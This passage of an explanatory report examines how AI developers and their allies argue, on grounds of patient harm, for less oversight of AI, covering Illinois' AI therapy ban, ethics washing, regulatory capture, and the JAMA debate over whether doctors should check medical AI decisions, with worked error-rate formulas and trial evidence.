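# How AI developers and vendors use ethical arguments to ask for less oversight

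## What is an ethical argument for less oversight of AI?

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes oppose a control on their product by arguing that the control harms the people it is meant to protect. In August 2025, for example, Illinois barred AI from acting as a therapist. The law exempted wellness apps such as the meditation guide Calm, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025), but it covered Ash, which its maker sells as the "first AI designed for therapy". The maker blocked users in Illinois and, according to Fortune (2025), asked them to email their legislators. It complained that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash but still allowed the unregulated chatbots that legislators had meant to regulate.

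Ethical framing means presenting a policy position as a matter of safety, fairness, access or some other moral value. A company that had just lost a market used it by making a case about patients, and supporters of Illinois' ban on AI therapy used it too. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* includes a statement from Bob Morgan, the state representative behind the bill, about chatbots giving "dangerous, non-clinical advice" to people in great need.

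### Kinds of oversight

Oversight means any check on an AI system by someone other than its maker or the system itself. The broadest kind is law, in which a legislature forbids a product or permits it on conditions, and an agency enforces the decision. In Illinois, for example, a state department can impose civil penalties on violators after a hearing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In premarket review, a regulator examines a product before anyone may sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new drugs. In an outside audit, an independent party examines the system before or after release, and may or may not have the power to stop anything. The last main kind is the human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Examples are a doctor who signs off on a diagnosis and a judge who holds a hearing before jailing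 a defendant whom an algorithm has scored as risky.

These checks burden developers and users in different ways. A premarket review delays a product only until it passes. A human in the loop adds work to every case for as long as the rule stands, and a reviewer who overrules a correct output adds an error that the system alone would not have made. An audit with no power to block a release adds little burden and may prevent little harm. A complaint that oversight does harm can therefore mean that patients wait for a tool or that human review makes the tool's decisions worse, and evidence for one complaint doesn't support the other.

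### The form of the argument

The arguments concern very different products, but most of them come down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. People suffer harm now, without the AI.
2. The AI would reduce that harm.
3. The control delays the AI or makes it work less well.
4. The control prevents less harm than it causes.

Therefore, legislators or regulators should loosen the control.

The harm in the first premise is called status quo harm, which is what people suffer today and would keep suffering during a delay. An essay in JAMA on autonomous medical AI applies this reasoning to doctors' checks on the AI. Other writers apply it to approval rules, driving laws, and rules that would slow one AI laboratory while its rivals continue.

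The argument compares the harm from delaying a product with the harm that a control would prevent. Let *B* be the harm that a sound product would avert each month and *T* the months of delay. Let *p* be the chance that the product has a serious defect which the control would catch, and *D* the harm that the defect would do. On average, the delay allows (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T* of harm, since only a sound product averts any, and the control prevents *p* × *D*. The argument succeeds if (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T* > *p* × *D*.

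Whether review saves more lives than it loses can depend on *p*, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a sound diagnostic tool saves ten lives a month, that review takes six months, and that a defect would kill 900 people before anyone noticed. If one tool in ten has such a defect, the delay from review leads to 54 deaths per tool on average, and review prevents 90. If one in twenty has it, the delay leads to 57 deaths and review prevents 45. Usually nobody knows the share of defective tools until many have been reviewed. For a human in the loop, the comparison is between the errors that reviewers introduce and the errors that they catch, case by case.

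Trials and statistics can in principle settle how much harm people suffer now, whether the AI would reduce it and whether the control slows the AI down, but it is easy to assume the answers instead. A control does not necessarily slow a technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) mentions scholars who think well-designed regulation stimulates innovation, while warning that badly designed rules can impose burdens greater than their gains.

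The comparison in the last premise is partly moral. Someone has to decide what counts as harm (a breach of privacy? a therapist's lost job?) and whether a death from a product the regulator allowed weighs the same as a death from an illness that a blocked product would have treated. People who make the argument also assume, usually without saying so, that the policy with the least total harm is the right one. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, shows in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) why this moral assumption can matter. She writes that people who object to surveillance because the data may hurt someone might accept it once safeguards reduce the harm, while people who think surveillance denies the watched equal respect might want a ban even if the balance of harms favoured allowing it.

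### Abolishing a control or replacing it

A company asking to "loosen" oversight might want repeal, an exemption, a later starting date, or a different control. State laws on AI therapy show how much controls can differ. According to DLA Piper, Nevada forbids companies to offer AI programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but their suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is not human, and the law restricts what they may do with users' information.

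If Ash's maker wanted Illinois to repeal its ban without replacing it, it would need evidence that therapy apps under no special rule do more good than harm. If it asked for Utah's law instead, it would need evidence that disclosure and data rules deal with most of the danger, for instance that people who know they are talking to a machine treat its advice with more caution. A trial showing that Ash relieves depression would help the case for repeal but provide almost no evidence about whether disclosure works.

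The request for a replacement is often the easier one to support, because it can be made without disputing the rule's purpose. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, who then ran the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, criticized a rule that required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack. He argued that a target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well at much lower cost, so he did not have to claim that the pollution was harmless.

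Some proposals would replace the state as the overseer of AI. The R Street Institute, a think tank, prefers private governance, in which insurers and voluntary standards bodies compete to supply rules and assurance. This is still oversight, because an insurer that inspects a model is not the model's maker. R Street expects users and developers to leave any private overseer whose assurances prove worthless. This pressure works for harms that customers can see and care about, but it is much weaker for harms to third parties, who don't choose the overseer.

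### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means displaying ethical commitments that change little, in order to look responsible or to avoid binding rules. It is the subject of an older dispute about ethics and AI regulation, and it differs from the four-premise argument. A company that does it presents its principles, its ethics board or some other voluntary commitment (a promise that no law obliges it to make or keep) as a reason why a law is unnecessary, while a company that makes the four-premise argument claims that the law would do damage. Readers can test the first claim by asking whether the commitments bind anybody, and the second by asking whether the argument's premises are true. The same company may well make both claims in one submission.

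The phrase goes back at least to a 2016 report by Castlebridge, cited in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021). Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, made the fuller criticism in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). He thought that companies and governments were treating ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option, and he called it the new industry self-regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for that. Wagner did not want companies to stop talking about ethics, but he proposed six minimum criteria for taking such talk seriously, including independent external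 oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger reached a harsher verdict after sitting on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and four were specialists in ethics. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta) reports that the group first asked Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automated facial identification. Industry members then pressed for the term to be removed, and the final text refers to "tensions" to be weighed. In slides from that March, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or substitute for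 regulation. He also objected that some situations have no ethically acceptable trade-off, which amounts to rejecting the harm comparison in those cases.

Metzinger had lost a drafting fight, which may have colored his account, but others support the main facts. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumers in the group, described the same pressure, and according to a study that Bietti quotes, corporate members insisted that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". The motive is harder to establish. The group suspended its work on legislation in November 2018 because the guidelines were running late, whether or not this helped industry. Companies did not make every cut. A section on long-term risks was removed after an ethicist and a philosopher threatened to resign over it. Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world.

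Later in 2019, The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* extended the charge to academia. In it, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher in AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, describes how technology companies paid for conferences and institutes whose work suited them. Ochigame distinguishes three possible outcomes for a technology: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments with little loss of profit, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans it. Ochigame argues that companies tend to accept either of the first two but not the third. While San Francisco and other cities were banning facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied for laws requiring tests for bias. Large firms may even prefer such a law to none, since they can afford compliance teams more easily than small firms can. A company can therefore be acting in its own interest even when it asks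 to replace a control rather than remove it.

Ochigame was both a witness and a campaigner against jail algorithms, but some of the evidence comes from the other side's own messages. Joichi Ito, who directed the Media Lab, complained privately that the Partnership on AI, a group founded by industry, would "water down" objections to algorithms used in bail decisions. More recently, critics have become suspicious of the word "safety" as well as "ethics". The AI Now Institute holds that most efforts under the safety label have been voluntary and led by industry, and Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge titled their 2025 paper on the subject *Anti-Regulatory AI*.

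*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) argues against dismissing ethics as worthless in technology policy, as some readers had by then. Bietti agreed that companies had weaponised the word "ethics" in support of deregulation, and thought most corporate ethics programmes morally wrong. But critics who make that moral judgement are doing ethics themselves. She also objected to treating law and ethics as rivals, because people rely on moral commitments whenever they write or interpret a law. Wagner came to a similar position. He and Sylvie Delacroix pointed to British healthcare, where professional ethics and regulation have long informed each other, and wrote that ethics must question the constraints of law as well as support them. Someone who argues that a safety rule leads to deaths is questioning the law in this way, and ethics washing elsewhere in the industry does not refute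 the argument.

### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Suspicion of companies' moral language also draws on older work in economics about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss narrowed the definition because people often alleged capture without showing that anyone had caused it. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation must turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and the industry must have intended this and brought it about. The "public interest" is difficult to define, and Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one might look for it in the statutes a legislature has passed.

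The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries can win such contests because a few firms each have a lot at stake, while the public's interest is spread thinly over millions of people. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially vulnerable to this kind of industry influence because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

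Regulatory capture can produce strict rules that keep competitors out. It can also happen when an industry presses for weaker rules, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture. Writing about regulation in general, they judged that corrosive capture is now probably much more common than industry campaigns for more regulation. A false argument that a safety control leads to deaths would be an effective way for an industry to press for weaker rules.

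Yandle's best-known model explains how moral argument and commercial interest come to support the same rule. As a government economist in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome his attacks on costly regulations, but found that some were afraid he would succeed. The model's name comes from the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle stressed that the details of the law mattered, because bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales but had no use for a ban on Sunday drinking. The Baptists could be relied on to monitor enforcement. Sometimes one party plays both roles, and Yandle described such bootleggers as being "in Baptist costumes". His examples included the corn growers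 who defended their ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming.

R Street applies the model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers, who gain if expensive rules burden smaller rivals. It grants that many of the advocates are sincere, but holds that the rules give the companies this opportunity "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That magnitude is still one side of the harm comparison. If the risks are large enough, a rule may be worth having even if it also enriches the leading companies.

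The pairing can form against a rule as easily as for one. Yandle observed that consumer groups who defend cautious drug approval help the companies whose drugs are already approved. By the same reasoning, patients who campaign for faster approval help the companies still waiting. Illinois had such interests on both sides, since therapists benefit from the state's therapy law and Ash's maker would gain if the ban were lifted. The governor said that the law would protect patients and also the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank friendly to free markets, cited his statement as proof of a double motive. A clinical trial is still needed to show whether Ash is better for a distressed person than the chatbots still open to them.

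## Would patients be safer if doctors did not check the AI's decisions?

In August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA, argued that patients may soon be safer if doctors do not check the AI's decisions. The essay disputes the position of the main American doctors' organizations. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist, and the American College of Physicians holds that it should not replace a doctor's decisions. The essay argues that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to give better care than a doctor, with or without AI. If so, requiring a doctor to approve each decision will injure some patients.

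The lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who once advised the White House on health policy. Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the same university. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online.

### The case against the human in the loop

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) claims that generative AI already matches or beats licensed doctors at five tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic disease. It accepts that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need people.

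An AI that is better than doctors could still benefit from a doctor's check, so the authors also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together. They give two reasons. The first is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and overrule an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is that doctors who rely on AI get less practice and lose skill. The authors compare medicine with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and where, by 2017, computers alone were better than the best teams of human and computer.

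Emanuel and Baker-Butler want to reduce a large harm. In a reply that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, they cite studies in which doctors made about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and prescribed drugs unsuitable for older people to between 15% and 35% of those living outside institutions. The first figure is uncertain, since Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the rate of misdiagnosis is high but nobody knows exactly how high.

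The authors forecast that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". They ask policymakers and doctors to "urgently devise approaches to workflow, liability, regulation, reimbursement and medical education", as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). They do not ask regulators to drop the doctor's check now. Emanuel complained to Southwick that nobody has settled when an AI is ready for patients, who answers for its mistakes or who pays for its work, and that these gaps keep researchers from testing it in real clinics. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a follow-up essay by Khosla and a co-author, called for experiments with "models that put AI in control". Asking to run experiments requires much less evidence than asking to treat patients without supervision, because an experiment can include safeguards and stop early.

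### The authors' interests and the essay's reception

Three of the four authors have commercial interests in the field. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was one of the first investors in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with holdings in health care, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. In the follow-up essay, Vinod Khosla disclosed a stake in a primary-care company that his son helped found, where doctors supervise AI assistants. A rule that let the AI work unsupervised could save such a company a lot in doctors' pay, though it might also make the company liable for mistakes that a supervising doctor is now responsible for.

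The authors disclosed these ties. The Medical Republic, a news site for doctors whose article is openly hostile to the essay, concedes that JAMA printed the authors' biographies, but complains that the journal did nothing to warn readers of possible bias. The oncologist Vinay Prasad objected instead that the disclosures included trivia, such as Emanuel's fee for a hospital lecture, and that "disclosing everything means hiding what's relevant". According to Southwick, Neal Khosla wrote on X that Curai's mission from the start was to prove that AI could outperform humans at the cognitive work of medicine. This suggests that the belief is sincere and long-held, but also that the company committed itself to it before most of the evidence existed.

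Much of the press presented the essay as research, although JAMA published it as a Perspective, which is an opinion column. According to The Medical Republic, JAMA's own press release called it a "peer-reviewed study", Forbes reported "new research", and Khosla's venture firm then promoted the coverage as research too. The authors did review the literature, and say they looked at every article since January 2024 that compared doctors with AI, but they ran no trial. Reports that "research" had found doctors to be a hazard gave their interpretation of other people's studies more authority than it deserved.

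### When a doctor's check adds errors

Emanuel's argument to Southwick was that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. A short formula shows when this is true. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI errs. A doctor reviews every case, corrects a share *s* of the AI's errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. The error rate after review is *e* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*, so review reduces errors only if

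*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose the doctor catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. Over 10,000 cases, three AI systems would have the following results.

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors the doctor corrects | Errors the doctor adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 95 | 345 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
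| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

The doctor's review cuts the first system's error rate from 5% to 3.45%. It makes almost no difference to the second, whose error rate is close to the break-even point, *f* / (*s* + *f*), of just under 2%. The same doctor raises the error rate of the third, Emanuel's 99.9% system, from 0.1% to about 1.05%, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

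So Emanuel's reasoning is valid, but it depends on *f* staying constant while the AI improves. Doctors who see an AI proved right month after month will probably override it less often, which would lower *f*. They may also catch fewer of its errors, which would lower *s*. At any given AI error rate, whether the doctor helps depends on the ratio of *s* to *f*, meaning how much more likely the doctor is to reject a wrong answer than a right one. A doctor who rejected answers at random would help only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. The doctor in the table is 50 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and still does harm once the AI's error rate drops below 2%.

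The formula also shows that the authors' second claim is not necessarily true. Suppose the doctor, working alone, would err in 10% of cases. The AI in the first row then makes half as many errors as the doctor, but the doctor's check still removes almost a third of the AI's errors, because the doctor notices some mistakes that the AI doesn't. Studies that compare the doctor and the AI working alone can't establish whether the check helps, because that depends on *s* and *f*, which have to be measured.

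A count of errors ignores their severity, which can reverse the result. In the last row of the table, the doctor removes five errors and adds a hundred. If the five were missed heart attacks and the hundred were unnecessary blood tests, most patients would want the doctor to keep checking. The benefit and harm of review are equal in that row if the errors the doctor catches are on average 20 times as harmful as those the doctor adds. Severity can also count against review. Overruling a correct cancer diagnosis does far more harm than letting an unneeded test through, so a doctor who makes the first kind of mistake could do net harm even at a 5% error rate.

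### AI against doctors

Recent studies mostly support the claim that AI can beat doctors at these tasks. In October 2026 Microsoft presented a diagnostic tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). In June Nature published studies of two systems, MIRA and Google's AMIE, that handle several stages of a patient's care. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that both did at least as well as doctors. In April Peter Brodeur and colleagues published five experiments in Science that compared OpenAI's o1 with hundreds of doctors, and a further comparison on randomly selected emergency room patients. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that o1 consistently did better,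 but recommends using such models only as an aid until researchers have tested them prospectively.

Other results are less favourable to AI. A review of 11 prospective studies of melanoma, with more than 2,500 patients, found AI and dermatologists about equally accurate, according to HealthDay (2026). Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, announced a 2026 study by its own researchers with the message that AI chatbots lack clinical reasoning. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the JAMA authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors and where they think AI and doctors work best together.

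The cited studies report large margins. Doctors who judged 159 simulated consultations rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of them, against 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a third study, an earlier Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, but those doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they would in practice. One cited study did randomize real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 in standard care. This is good evidence about insulin doses, but a narrow basis for conclusions about managing chronic disease in general.

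Nearly all the other data come from written cases and simulated tasks, according to epocrates, and the authors list this as a caveat. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and put them in order. A study from Oxford (Bean and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this preparation makes a big difference, because AI did much worse at diagnosis when lay people described a case to it than when it received a clinical write-up. Emanuel and Baker-Butler call this "just a bad study" because its participants were describing someone else's illness, and some described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as merely bad. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to their own best evidence, the AMIE consultations, in which the patients were actors describing someone else's illness.

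The authors also discount a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates objects that the models in the favourable studies are also out of date. The authors' choice is partly fair, since an old model that lost to doctors is a poor guide to what a new one can do, while an old model that won probably understates it. But that reasoning applies only to the AI's accuracy. How often doctors spot its mistakes is a fact about doctors, and we can't infer it from improvements in the model.

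### AI and doctors together

Several reviews have pooled studies of doctors who work with AI. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that doctors with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, and that factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36% even where documentation improved. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. In breast imaging, Lyu (2026) found that AI assistance did not significantly improve human performance overall.

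The JAMA article relies on two older reviews. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, from 2025, covers 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics, it concluded that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The review's abstract adds that AI did help clinicians, especially junior ones, but that the pair rarely achieved everything their combined strengths should allow. Clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they first made up their own minds. The other review, from 2024, pooled 106 experiments with people and AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the result where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made it significantly worse where the AI was better. This matches the pattern the JAMA article describes, but it is an average over many kinds of task, most of them outside medicine.

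The best-known experiment is a Stanford trial from October 2024. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, according to epocrates. The trial used only a handful of written cases. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a later paper by the same group on how to manage patients after diagnosis. In that study, doctors who had the chatbot did about as well as the chatbot alone, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that doctors make a good AI's results worse.

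Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely most on a study of 461 real visits to a virtual clinic. An AI questioned the patients online and recommended treatment, and doctors who could see the recommendations then made their own. Judges rated the doctors' recommendations worse than the AI's. The use of real patients answers the complaint about written cases, but Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the researchers chose simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Letting an AI handle the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to a doctor may work very well, but about a fifth of these patients would still need the doctor.

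Most of this research is also limited as evidence about oversight. In the Stanford trial, doctors worked on the case themselves and could ask an AI for advice, whereas a human in the loop has to approve or reject the AI's own decision. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may well ignore good advice more often than a doctor who has to give a reason for rejecting a finished plan. The studies show that doctors often fail to use an AI's good advice, but they provide much less evidence about how well doctors would check its decisions.

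### What happened in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to AI in real use comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and are not physicians, treat most of its patients. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment. The officer can follow or ignore the comments.

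An early version provides rough values for the formula. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024. The reviewers judged 115 of the AI's responses potentially harmful, so *e* is about 7.8%. The clinicians followed this advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48, so *s* is about 42%. Their judgment was a net benefit over always following the AI only if they rejected sound advice in fewer than 48 of the other 1,354 visits, or about 3.5%.

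The clinicians probably rejected it more often than that. The AI's response dealt with all or most of the clinical issues in 97% of visits, yet in 548 visits a risk in the clinician's original notes went uncorrected. By a count of errors alone, the clinicians' discretion may have done more harm than good. The comparison is loose, because the tool commented on the clinicians' work rather than making decisions, and because the reviewers judged notes rather than patients' health. Follow-up found that none of the 115 harmful responses had injured anyone.

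*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of a newer version. Researchers assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a harmful prescription. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

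The officers who had the tool kept better records. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of the other group, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so chance could explain the difference.

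Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, used this result against the JAMA essay. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji wrote that years of work on the quality of care have shown that doing better on measurable steps does not always improve health, and that in Kenya "the process improved, but the outcome did not". The warning is sound, and it applies to most of the studies that the essay cites. It also applies to an earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the later trial did not show that the outcome stayed the same. Its designers chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, and the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Thirteen fewer would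 be a big improvement, because treatment fails for only about 20 in 1,000 patients to begin with.

The trial also did not include a group that the AI treated alone, so it can't show whether patients would have done better without the clinician's judgment. One part of it does support Emanuel's side. A panel of physicians examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716. The officers therefore failed to make full use of a great deal of good advice, but it is uncertain whether American doctors would do the same. They have much longer training and, if algorithm aversion does grow with expertise, might reject even more.

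### The doctors' replies

The cardiologist Eric Topol responded to the essay on X, Southwick reported. He wrote that because the studies did not come from real-world medicine, the argument that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". Emanuel largely agrees about the evidence, and blames the shortage of real-world studies on the lack of rules for liability and payment. Topol's post does not oppose such studies, though it would be unfair for doctors to demand real-world proof and also oppose every trial that would supply it.

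John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the cited studies, including the Oxford study, contradict the authors, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). Emanuel answered that the forecast was about AI four years from now. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to change the rules today.

Whyte's deeper objection is that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". Doctors comfort people, explain choices and take responsibility, and a test of diagnostic accuracy measures none of this. Robert Wachter, the physician whose book *A Giant Leap* the essay disputes, agrees that AI often beats doctors once it has the relevant facts, and that doctors may get in the way. But he thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler neglect what else doctors bring. He compares doctors to doormen, whose value people notice only after automatic doors have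 replaced them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the comparison fails because keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone.

Even if Whyte and Wachter are right, their argument only supports having doctors. The dispute is about whether doctors should be able to overrule the AI's diagnosis, and a doctor could examine, explain and console without that power. Prasad makes the related point that a nurse, rather than an oncologist, could console a cancer patient.

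Both sides also have stories. Jolene Ackerson, a consultant who used to work in intensive care, recalls in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* helping several patients by acting on a feeling that something was wrong when their scans and scores showed no change. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Kenyan clinician called Njeri describes a child she would have sent home if AI Consult had not flagged a condition that a specialist then confirmed. Ackerson's cases would count toward *s* and Njeri's toward the harm from ignoring the AI. People remember when a hunch or a warning turned out to be right, so we can't judge from stories like these how often either one is wrong.

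Doctors have a financial interest in this question, as the Khoslas do through their investments, so the AMA's claims need checking too. The AMA represents people whose work and income would shrink if AI could treat patients without them, and a rule that requires a doctor's approval guarantees demand for doctors. The AMA's framework on AI, which came out in the same week as the essay, says that the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Yet Whyte told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" because this is health care for people, which is not evidence that their involvement works. Prasad adds that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, such as doctors who consult for the makers of the drugs they favour.

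### Weak reviewers and better checks

Some people who do not share the essay authors' investments agree with part of its case. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators rely too much on individual clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* in The Regulatory Review, Price thinks most clinicians have neither the expertise nor the time to do this. They often fail to recognize a flawed model even with tools designed to expose its flaws. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, makes them worse at catching mistakes, as do heavy workloads, which are most common in poorly funded hospitals.

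Automation bias leads doctors to approve too many of the AI's decisions, which lowers *s*, while algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, leads them to reject too many, which raises *f*. Either makes review less useful, and a profession can have both at once. In Penda's clinics, the same group of officers adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations and ignored much of the good advice.

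A weak reviewer can also protect the AI's developers instead of patients. Toro-Tobon argued in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026) that having doctors check the AI shifts responsibility for safety from its developers to the doctors. In his example, a doctor sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid, but the AI reports probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means extra paperwork, and blame if the AI was right. The legal scholar Michelle Mello raised a similar worry with Wachter, who recounts it in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). Her worry was that a doctor learns to trust an AI after it has been right 20 times in a row, and the patient then sues the doctor when it goes wrong.

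None of these critics concludes that medical AI needs less oversight overall. Price wants regulators to test AI systems as independent tools that get little help from clinicians, and wants experts to audit random samples of their decisions afterwards. This would move the checking from tired individuals to people with the time and data to do it well. Regulators have begun to consider such tests. The FDA has raised the idea of assessing generative AI somewhat as examiners assess doctors, and Utah is already trying out AI that renews prescriptions.

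A doctor could also review only some of the AI's decisions. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases, and the doctor from the table catches half of the errors but spoils 1% of the correct answers. Without review, 10,000 cases contain 100 errors. If the doctor reviews them all, 149 remain. Now suppose the AI can mark 1,000 cases as uncertain, and 80 of the 100 errors are among them. A doctor who reviews only those cases corrects 40 errors and adds about 9, which leaves 69. In this example, partial review leaves fewer errors than either full review or no review, the two arrangements in dispute between the AMA and the JAMA paper. It works only if the AI marks the right cases. If the AI gives its worst mistakes a high confidence rating, they reach patients without review. A random audit could find those mistakes, but not in time for the first patients.

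## Do approval rules keep useful medical AI from patients?

Medical AI products usually need a regulator's permission before they can be sold. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software helps radiologists read scans, asked the FDA to waive this requirement for certain radiology products, including its competitors'. The company argued that American patients were waiting for tools that patients in Sydney and London already had. The FDA refused in April 2026. Medical device makers in Europe made a similar argument against the EU's AI Act and got a postponement but no exemption.

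### Harrison.ai's petition

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to how much control they need, and the petition concerned products in the middle class. To sell one, a company normally has to send the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The company must then wait until the FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, according to the notice of the petition in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. A device can often pass this comparison without any evidence that patients live longer.

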